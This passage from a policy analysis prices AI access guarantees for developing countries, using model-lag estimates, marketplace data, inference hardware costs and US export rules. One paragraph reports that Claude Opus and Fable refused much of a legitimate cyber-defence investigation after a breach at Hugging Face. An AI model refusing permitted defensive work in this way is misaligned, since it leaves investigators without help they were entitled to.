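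| Cyber defence | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Reasoning about objects in photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI, from a test on furniture assembly |
| Work on a single consumer graphics card | Up to 12 months | Epoch AI |

The state should then put both ends of the range into the formula. For the software projects, with value doubling each year, the guarantee would add 29% if the gap is six months and 44% if it is ten. If the obligations are worth accepting at 44% but not at 29%, the government should pay for better tests before it signs.

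## Valuing the gap for a developing economy

The other number in the lag formula, the growth rate, depends on how people use the model. Six months of progress may be worth little to a translator but a great deal to a team defending a power company's network. A state should therefore sort its uses of AI before it prices a guarantee.

### Three groups of use

A near-frontier model already does well at routine uses such as translation, tutoring, advice to farmers and most office work, so a better one adds little. In long software tasks, a weaker model can do much of the work, but it makes more mistakes and people spend more time correcting them. For the few uses that require a frontier model, such as parts of cyber defence and research in which only the first result counts, a slightly weaker model may be worth nothing.

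In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. They scored each model on an index of benchmark results, then averaged the scores of the models customers used for each kind of work. The average was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best model on sale scored above 0.7, so even programmers mostly bought weaker models.

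The importance of a type of work is a poor guide to which group it falls into. Customers paid about $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, much the same as for translation, but $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results).

OpenRouter has no category for tutoring or farm advice. Both probably count as routine where the subject is well documented and the language is widely written, but they may not elsewhere. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages offer little text for training, use AI less even after allowing for income and internet access. A better model can raise use quickly. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. In a country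 with a less common language, a new model may help tutoring as much as it helps software.

Cyber defence is frontier-only because defenders compete with attackers. If attackers have only free models, a defender with a better one has a chance of finding flaws first. But after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's investigators tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the analysis because it resembled an attack. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the investigators then made progress with a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2. A guarantee for cyber defence should therefore promise approved defenders access without those refusals.

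### What buyers choose when both kinds are on sale

In 2025, buyers usually paid much more for closed models, which should be rare if free models were nearly as good. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, examined OpenRouter's data from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue, at six times the price of open ones. Yet the open models that people used scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science.

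Nagle and Yue then looked for customers using a closed model when an open one scored higher and cost less. Moving all of them to the open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving came to $24.8 billion for 2025, though OpenRouter handled less than 1% of that market.

Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports that Nagle attributes the limited use of open models partly to the cost of rebuilding systems designed around a closed model and to worries about reliability, regulation and security. He thinks some buyers are mistaken, for example in believing that an open model makes their data public. Closed models may also be better in ways that benchmarks miss. A country with few AI systems has little to rebuild, so in an access bargain it shouldn't pay for a guarantee just because American companies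 find it expensive to switch, but it should pay for better quality.

More recent data suggest that quality explains much of the premium in programming, and that buyers readily switch models for simpler work. The cloud company Vercel routes AI requests for software businesses. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 11% of its customers' tokens in April 2026 to 36% in July, but still accounted for only 8.6% of spending. In coding agents, which are programs that write and edit software with little supervision, Anthropic received more than 80% of spending, even though customers can change models by editing one line.

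Switching also requires testing the new model, so it takes more work than that edit. Vercel valued every request at list price, which ignores discounts. But habit alone can't easily explain why buyers in the same market moved so quickly to cheap models for some work and kept paying for expensive ones for coding.

The change was even larger on OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz reported that open-weight models accounted for 69% of its tokens by June 2026, compared with the 20% that Nagle and Yue had found a year earlier. Neither marketplace counts models that people run on their own machines, so both miss some open-weight use.

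A guarantee might offer cheaper access instead of better models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. A discount on the cheapest models would therefore lose half its value in little more than a year. Prices for the top models show no clear decline, so a discount on those should hold its value longer.

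### From better models to more output

Even when a better model clearly does more work, the economy may gain much less. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

| Tools in use | Increase in commits (recorded code changes) | Increase in releases |
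|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | about 40% | 10% |
| All tools, including autonomous agents | 180% | 30% |

The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%. The researchers found more new apps in four large marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months. The data don't cover software that companies write for internal use.

They attribute the smaller gains in releases to the human work that follows the coding, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose code and review matter equally at one stage of production, and both start at 1. With that elasticity,

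output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.4 and review stays the same, output rises by 23%. Multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Once reviewers are the bottleneck, a better coding model adds almost no output unless it also reduces the need for review.

The GitHub results also give a rough growth rate for the lag formula. The increase in releases due to AI tripled in the about three years between GitHub's autocomplete tool, launched in June 2022, and the autonomous agents, which is 44% a year. Commits give 65% a year. With a lag of eight months, the guarantee's share of AI's value is 22% if the state counts releases, 28% if it counts commits, and 37% if it assumes yearly doubling. Releases are closest to what customers receive, though some of the growth came from better tools built around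 the models.

The gain from AI also depends on programmers' experience. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that beginners gained almost nothing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found larger effects among less active developers, but developers who are rarely active on GitHub may still have years of experience. If Utrecht's result also holds for newer tools, a country with few senior programmers would gain less from both free and frontier models.

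### How many people would benefit

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The gap widened from 10.6 percentage points in the second half of 2025 to 12.1. In the South, 65.7% of people used the internet, compared with 90.1% in the North.

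If internet use in the South rose to the Northern level and the same proportion of internet users took up AI as now, AI use would be about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is optimistic, because people who come online last may have less money and fewer digital skills than those already online. Microsoft's figures also count anyone who has used AI and don't measure how much they gained from it.

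### The case for valuing a small lead more highly

For a software exporter, losing a contract to a firm with a newer model may also make the next one harder to win, because the winner gains experience, a reputation and money to invest. Suppose exports of $1 billion a year would grow by 10% a year with frontier models but by 8% with free ones. After ten years, annual exports would be $2.16 billion with free models instead of $2.59 billion. The national loss would be smaller than the difference in sales, since some of the workers would find other jobs.

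The GitHub results suggest that an eight-month lag would leave developers with about 5% fewer releases than their competitors, and that this difference would stay roughly constant. The loss would compound only if early contracts made later ones easier to win. That is plausible for a young export industry, and a government could check it by asking its exporters why they lost recent bids.

Frontier models may also open new kinds of work that older tests don't measure. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that many of the most impressive advantages of frontier models don't appear on public benchmarks. Coding agents are an example. Cloutier and colleagues contend that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its high scores. But they consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, released in the summer of 2026, capable of many of the tasks that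 made Anthropic's coding tools so profitable.

Anthropic had made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, more than a year earlier. The wait was about eight months when measured from Claude Opus 4.5, where their current era begins, compared with under five months on their benchmarks. A state that expects new kinds of work to appear should therefore assume a longer wait than the usual lag estimates.

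### A worked example

Suppose the middle-income country with the national data centre has 40 million people, of whom 26 million are of working age. The figures below are invented unless they come from the evidence above.

- **Routine uses:** As in the Global South generally, 15.4% of working-age people use AI, or about 4 million. The best model is worth $175 a year to each of them, or $700 million in total. Better models raise this value by 10% a year, and free models are five months behind.
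- **Long software tasks:** The country has 50,000 developers, and the best model is worth $5,000 a year to each, or $250 million. This value grows by 44% a year, and free models are eight months behind.
- **Frontier-only uses:** These are worth $50 million a year, and free models can do none of them. The supplier includes its restricted models in the guarantee.
- **Access:** If the country doesn't sign, it gets only free models. They run as reliably as the hosted service and cost the same to use.

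| Use | Yearly value with the best model | What the guarantee adds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine uses | $700 million | $27 million | 4% |
| Long software tasks | $250 million | $54 million | 22% |
| Frontier-only uses | $50 million | $50 million | 100% |
| Total | $1 billion | $131 million | 13% |

Frontier-only uses make up 5% of the value of AI to this country but 38% of the value the guarantee adds. If a supplier kept its restricted models out of the agreement, the guarantee would add only $81 million a year.

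The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | What the guarantee adds |
|---|---|
| Free models can do half of the frontier-only work | $106 million |
| Lags of 4 months (routine) and 6 months (software) | $114 million |
| Lags of 6 months (routine) and 10 months (software) | $148 million |
| Routine uses gain 25% a year instead of 10% | $166 million |
| The value of software tasks doubles each year | $170 million |
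| A new kind of work appears | $191 million |
| A tenth of the routine work turns out to be frontier-only | $199 million |
| The country gets only 80% of the free models' value | $305 million |

The row for new work assumes that frontier models make one new kind of work possible during a five-year agreement, that this work is worth $300 million a year, and that free models can do it a year later. With only free models, the country would lose $300 million once, an average of $60 million a year over the agreement.

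Sorting the work correctly matters more here than measuring the lag precisely. Moving a tenth of the routine work into the frontier-only group adds $67 million to the estimate, while varying the lag across its whole range changes it by only $34 million. The government should therefore focus its tests of free models on routine work where a mistake would be expensive.

Bringing more people online could be worth more than the whole guarantee. If AI use rose from 15.4% to 21%, and the new users gained as much as the existing ones, routine uses would be worth about $260 million more a year. Free models alone would provide about $250 million of that, before subtracting the cost of the connections.

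The result depends most on the assumption that the country can run free models as well as a supplier runs its hosted service. If the country gets only 80% of the free models' value on routine and software work, the guarantee is worth more than twice as much, because the loss applies to nearly everything the country does with AI. Six days of server downtime a month would be enough to cause this loss.

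## Costing the hardware, power and staff needed to run a free model

The worked example assumed that the country could run free models as reliably as a commercial host and at the same cost. Neither is likely for a government that has never run one. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presented Kimi K3 as affordable computing for less developed countries, which may download, run and adapt it freely. Besides the downloaded file, a government needs AI chips, servers, electricity, cooling and engineers to run the model, and most of these cost the same whether or not anyone is using it.

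### How many chips Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3*, the developer's description of the model, each weight takes four bits, or half a byte, which comes to 1.4 terabytes (TB) in total. The technology blog Interconnected gives the download size as 1.56 TB. The difference is probably scaling factors for the four-bit numbers and some parts that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

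All of this has to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips, even though K3 uses only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, to produce each token. The number of chips needed therefore depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

Nvidia's B300 chip has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold Kimi K3's weights. But the model also needs working memory for the text each user sends and receives, and servers usually come with eight chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a free program for running models, recommends eight B300s as the easiest arrangement but warns that K3 barely fits. Eight chips have about 2.3 TB, which leaves roughly 0.7 TB for everything besides the weights.

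Older chips have less memory, so K3 needs more of them. Eight B200s have slightly less memory than the size of the download, and vLLM puts the minimum at 16. For the older H200, vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives a recipe for 16 chips, while NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32. Northflank, a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use and has published no minimum. A system of that size suits a company with customers worldwide, but a ministry could start with eight newer chips.

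### The yearly bill

Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 chip at roughly $40,000, so eight cost about $320,000. Suppose the middle-income country's government buys two eight-chip servers, so that one can keep running if the other fails. Apart from the chip price, the figures below are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16 at $40,000, replaced after four years | $160,000 |
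| Servers, storage and networking | Half the price of the chips, also over four years | $80,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 40 kilowatts at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $53,000 |
| Engineers | Six at $60,000 each, including overheads | $360,000 |
| Space, repairs and internet connection | | $47,000 |
| Total | | $700,000 |

The power figure is based on 1.8 kilowatts per chip, plus 40% for cooling. As a check, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a large Chinese data centre uses 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts for each of its roughly 113,000 chips, which are less powerful.

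Engineers account for just over half the bill. Six is about the fewest who could keep a service running day and night, and the work is difficult. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a small hosting company's account of setting up the model, describes splitting K3 across two servers, one to process users' requests and the other to generate the answers, with about 3 TB of ordinary memory for inactive conversations. Good engineering can also make the model run much faster on the same chips. In vLLM's tests, adding a small helper model that drafts text for K3 to check raised the speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370.

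The government could rent the chips instead. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour per chip, so sixteen would cost between $317,000 and $420,000 a year. Owning, powering and housing them costs $340,000 in the example. Renting avoids the large upfront purchase, but the government still has to pay the engineers.

### Low use, high use and hosted prices

The two servers cost $80 an hour however much work they do, so the cost per token depends on how busy they are.

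Lambda, which rents out AI chips, ran K3 on sixteen B200s. The chips handled 32 requests at a time, with four tokens of input for each token of output, and processed 1,492 tokens a second in total. At $80 an hour, that comes to $14.90 per million tokens.

SemiAnalysis tested K3 on coding agents and measured 6,083 tokens a second from each B300 chip, while each user received 50 a second. At that rate, sixteen chips would process about 97,000 tokens a second, at a cost of $0.23 per million tokens.

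Faster chips explain only a little of this 65-fold difference in speed. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* found that a B300 processes about 1.5 times as many tokens as a B200. Serving more users at once helps, because the chips can read a set of weights from memory once and use it for many requests. Coding agents also send the same files and instructions repeatedly. The servers can reuse most of their earlier work on that text, but the repeated tokens still count towards the total.

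Hosted prices are lower for repeated input. ModelIndex's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that on 5 October, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for repeated input and $15 for output. At those prices, Lambda's mix would cost $5.40 per million tokens. If the coding agents' tokens were 95% repeated input, 4% new input and 1% output, they would cost $0.56 per million.

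| Cost per million tokens | Own servers, busy day and night | Own servers, busy 40 hours a week | Hosted by Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, 32 requests at a time | $14.90 | $62.50 | $5.40 |
| Coding agents, many users | $0.23 | $0.96 | $0.56 |

Running the model itself saves the government money only if its programmers keep the servers fully busy for about 69 hours a week. An office that works 40 hours a week can't do that, but a commercial host can sell idle server time to customers in other time zones.

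The document row makes the government's servers look somewhat worse than they are, because B300s are faster than the chips Lambda used and could probably handle more than 32 requests at once. But to match $5.40, the servers would have to process an average of 4,100 tokens a second all year, nearly three times the speed Lambda measured.

Hosted prices are also falling. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot launched the model in October at $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the new model has as many parameters as K3, so a government could load it onto the servers it already had. To match the new price, however, those servers would have to do 50% more work.

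A ministry that runs its own copy is therefore paying mostly to keep its files in the building and to make sure that no host can cut it off. In the 40-hour document case, it would process about 11 billion tokens a year. Moonshot would handle these for $60,000, while running the model in-house would cost the ministry another $640,000. The extra expense may be justified for tax records or defence, but it is high for translating leaflets.

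### A small model on one graphics card

A model with 30 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on their own computers.

Suppose a clinic buys a $4,000 computer that lasts four years, and each year spends $150 on electricity and $500 on its share of a technician's time. The total is $1,650 a year. If the computer writes 50 tokens a second and reads four tokens for each one it writes, it can process about 1.7 billion tokens in a year of 40-hour weeks, which works out to roughly $1 per million tokens. At a tenth of that use, the cost rises to nearly $10 per million.

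Below about 300 million tokens a year, the clinic would spend less on hosted K3, which is a far better model. Hosted copies of small models are cheaper still. But the clinic's own computer works when the internet is down, and patient records never leave the building. In return, the clinic accepts a lag of up to a year.

A clinic can also afford the total cost without outside help, unlike the cost of running K3. A supplier that saves the clinic only $1,650 can't expect much in return.

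### Where the chips, data centres and power are

Most countries have few AI chips or none. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computers) in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Computing power was even more concentrated. In 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters, and China had about 15%.

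*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), puts data centre power capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. Latin America has about 2 gigawatts, less than 2% of the total, but about 8% of the world's people. These figures include ordinary data centres, which may be why the American share is only about half.

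Reliable electricity is unevenly spread too, and roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. A small installation can run on a poor grid with a backup diesel generator. If the power failed for 10% of the year and diesel electricity cost $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, fuel would add only about $9,000 to the ministry's bill, plus the price of the generator. Power cuts at the user's end matter more, since they also cut off access to hosted models.

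Even China has far less computing power at its largest sites than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated for Epoch AI that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

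These comparisons matter much more for training than for inference. Epoch AI says that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while K3 runs on eight. If chips run at 40% of their top speed during training, the ministry's sixteen B300s would need about 20 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the highest threshold in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. Horinger would need about four days.

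The ministry's servers could reach the lowest threshold in those proposals, 10²¹ FLOP, in about 17 hours. An agreement with a limit that low would have to cover machines that a government had bought just for inference. A higher limit would let the government run its own models without inspectors in the server room.

### What hosted access is worth with no lag

Hosted access includes chips, power and engineers as well as the model, so it can be valuable even if the free model is just as good. If the free model has no lag (L = 0), the guarantee's share of AI's value, 1 − a·e^(−gL), becomes 1 − a, where a is the fraction of the free model's value that the country can get. For a state that has no data centre and can't buy hosting elsewhere, a is close to zero for large models, so the guarantee provides nearly all of their value.

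If the state can buy hosted K3 from another company, a is close to one. The guarantee then adds only what the state saves on the price, plus any improvement in reliability.

The saving could still be large. Suppose the 4 million people in the worked example who use AI for routine tasks each process 10,000 tokens a day, in the same mix as Lambda's test. They would use 14.6 trillion tokens a year, costing $79 million at Moonshot's price for K3 or $53 million at its price for K3.1 Pro. A supplier that provided this service free would save the country two or three times the $27 million that better models added to routine uses.

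These are upper estimates, because small models can do much of the routine work for less. The estimates also assume that the supplier pays the full cost.

### Compute as the currency of a bargain

If models are free but expensive to run, a supplier might offer computing power, which it can still withhold, unlike published weights. In November 2026, TechNode carried a report that the American company Oracle had cancelled, under US pressure, a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese technology company Tencent.

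Chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones. O'Keefe worried that a state could leave an agreement and keep its hardware, but if it had been replacing a quarter of its chips each year, it would lose its capacity over the next four years. Its share of world capacity would fall even faster. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's total had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips would have less than 1% of its original share after four years. A recipient should therefore be wary of a guarantee of a fixed number of chips.

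The supplier still has to offer something the state can't easily buy. ModelIndex found 26 offers of hosted K3 from 21 companies, and a state could have bought from any of them without signing a treaty. Fourteen of the offers had lower input prices than Moonshot's. For Lambda's mix of input and output, the cheapest offer cost $3.12 per million tokens, 42% below Moonshot's price, although that host was available only 90% of the time.

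Competition among hosts doesn't guarantee low prices or continued access. Interconnected reports that K3's licence requires any hosting company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which could let Moonshot keep prices up. Many hosts, including Amazon, are American, so the US government could try to stop them from serving states that haven't signed.

Moonshot and Alibaba would have good reason to keep selling. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, that Chinese AI companies earn little from text models at home and depend increasingly on foreign customers. As long as those companies have enough chips, a US-led supplier can make hosted K3 more expensive or less reliable for an outsider but can't cut off access to it.

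Better small models also make a promise of compute less valuable. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If a supplier had promised a state enough compute for that level of performance, the promise would have lost nearly all its value in two years. Compute for long software tasks should hold its value better, because using more of it still improves the answers.

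### Huawei's chips as another source

Huawei's chips look much better for inference than for training. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, half that of a B300. The B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, which often matters more when a model is writing its answer. Sixteen 950DTs would have the same total memory and memory speed as eight B300s, for the same $320,000. The 950DTs would probably be slower in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature.

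The people Graylin and Triolo spoke to in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. The two researchers disagree about Huawei's new system, which links up to 8,192 chips. Graylin considers it a costly but workable way to speed up training, but thinks it does much less to cut the cost of inference. Triolo thinks it should be especially useful for high-volume inference, as well as for training models built like K3. Independent tests could settle the disagreement, but the full system was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

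Chip supply is the bigger problem for other countries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output is roughly 8% of Nvidia's, if Nvidia's chips are on average as fast as the B300. This makes Huawei about twice as important for inference as the usual comparison of computing power suggests, but it is still a small producer.

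China also needs most of these chips itself. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed selling them abroad. In July, James (2026) described one source of that demand in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, a site that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had filled entirely with Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects a shortage of fast memory to limit Huawei's production. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

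A foreign ministry is therefore more likely to use Huawei's chips over the internet than to own them. K3.1 Pro already runs on them, according to TechNode, so Chinese companies could serve foreign customers from data centres in China. This would give a state another place to buy inference, but it would not free the state from relying on foreign hosts or enable it to train a large model.

### When power or skills run out first

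Gomes argues that a lack of compute comes before every other barrier, because a country can't train large models without it. This is convincing for training but less so for inference. If a supplier gave the ministry the sixteen chips it needs, the ministry would save $160,000 of its $700,000 yearly bill. Free servers and networking would raise the saving to $240,000, about a third of the total. The ministry would still have to compete with technology companies to hire six engineers.

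Staff account for a smaller share of the cost as the installation grows. Ten engineers might manage 160 chips. If the other costs rose tenfold, the total would be about $4 million a year, 60% of it for hardware. At Horinger's scale, the country would also need 170 megawatts of dependable power. Free chips are therefore worth most to a country that already has the staff and electricity to use them. For a government with one small server room, hosted inference is usually the better offer because the host supplies the engineers.

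## Reading the terms of American access offers

A government that lacks the staff to run its own servers can buy the whole service from abroad. Since 2025, the US government has been helping American companies sell complete AI systems to foreign buyers. Before signing, a buyer should establish what it would receive, what it must do in return, who can stop the supply, and on what grounds. The grounds are easy to overlook, but a customer has less reason to keep its promises if the supplier can cut it off even when it has kept them all.

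The offers made by early December 2026 mostly require buyers to protect the technology and keep it away from China. Their published terms don't limit the models a buyer may train, so the offers are not full access bargains. They do suggest how an American benefit guarantee might work.

### What the American AI Exports Program supplies

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 with an executive order on exporting the American AI "stack", meaning the layers of technology in a working AI service. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set the terms for companies taking part. Each group of companies must offer hardware or cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications, though a customer can choose to buy only some of these.

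Most of the conditions apply to the sellers. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans must own at least 51% of any company that supplies a closed model. A consortium can't include members, subcontractors or local partners from "countries of concern", which include China. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models in its own country.

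The rules for open-weight models are looser. A foreign developer's model qualifies if an American company deploys, adapts and supports it, unless the developer comes from a country of concern. A package could therefore include a French open-weight model but not Kimi K3. If the buyer received its own copy of the weights, neither the consortium nor the US government could take them back.

Selection for the program doesn't guarantee finance. Applicants can ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or insurance against political risk, but a selected consortium gets only a priority referral to the agencies that provide them, and each agency decides under its own rules. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025) adds that support may come through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates several agencies. Selection doesn't guarantee an export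 licence either. The US government has promised to promote the packages, but a foreign buyer should not count on loans or chips until it has signed contracts for them.

Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. By then the US government had begun to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", and had renamed the programme to match. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts only 19 lead companies for the 33 consortia, including Microsoft and IBM, because several lead more than one. American commercial diplomats will present the packages as a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Salesforce's package runs AI agents on its own cloud platform, using its own models and other companies'. A second route opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal and don't offer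 the full stack.

The programme excludes nobody, and American companies can sell outside it, where the government may still help them. Buying one of its packages requires no promise to limit AI development, so the packages are part of a state's outside option. The programme itself adds faster licensing, some diplomatic help and perhaps cheaper finance. On a $100 million loan, an interest rate two percentage points below the market rate would save the buyer about $2 million in the first year. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway.

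### Chip deals with Qatar and its neighbours

In the largest recent agreement, announced separately on 23 November, the US government agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there.

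In return, Qatar accepts security requirements for physical and remote access to the chips, and checks on customers' identities. Commerce will monitor compliance. The announcement mentions no limit on training, although the chips could train a frontier model. If QAI's 100,000 chips were all B300s working together at 40% of their top speed, in about 12 days they could perform 10²⁶ operations, ten times the highest threshold in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

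Two-thirds of the chips will remain in American-run data centres, so they are more like hosted access than hardware that Qatar holds. A buyer that wants independence should value them differently from chips its own company controls.

Other countries in the region are also getting easier access. In July, Reuters reported that the US government had loosened controls on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates (*US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, Gulf Times, 2026). Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes a plan by Nvidia's partners to use more than 200,000 Nvidia chips in Israel by 2030. The Israeli plan is a company's project, so it is weak evidence of what the US government would ask for in a treaty.

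### The AI Diffusion Rule and the limits of controlling weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to an access bargain. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination, the buyer's security and the amount of computing power. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, includes an exception for companies from a list of favoured countries, provided the companies promised not to rent the chips to companies from elsewhere for training the most advanced models. Another exception covered small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips per buyer each year. The sixteen B300s in the ministry example would have been far below that limit.

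The rule also placed a new control on model weights. The basic requirement, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, was a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the destination. Open-weight models were exempt.

That exemption made sense because no government can usefully withhold a file that is already public. It also implies a minimum capability for controls on closed models, since guarding a closed model's weights achieves little once a free model is just as good. That minimum rises whenever someone publishes a better free model. AGORA's summary describes the compute threshold as adjustable, so it could have been raised too.

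However, training compute is a poor way to locate the floor. By Epoch AI's estimates, even GPT-5 would have been below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute. A developer could therefore publish a model as good as a controlled one with far less compute than the threshold.

Commerce never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it announced plans to rescind and replace the rule, and Pillsbury notes that companies then had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. Commerce formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026.

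### A withdrawn draft and its replacement

In early 2026, the Commerce Department drafted another worldwide rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, which would give the US government broad control over whether and on what conditions other countries could build AI data centres. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that, for exports of 200,000 chips or more, the department was considering whether to require the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

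Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. An unnamed US official told Freifeld that it "was always a draft and remains a draft". The idea of tying large orders to investment and security has persisted. Qatar's 300,000 chips exceed the draft's threshold, its agreement has security terms, and the announcement linked the deal to a wider economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States. Commerce didn't say the investment was a condition, but a state negotiating today should still expect investment to come up.

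The replacement is narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule published on 19 November, requires foreign data centres that use advanced American chips to have a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

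The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file certain reports. If the middle-income country were one of these five, its ministry would need an American licence to import servers, while an American cloud company could build a data centre there without one, making hosted access easier to get than hardware. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, so a buyer elsewhere should find out what would happen to undelivered chips if its country were added.

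### The suspension of June 2026

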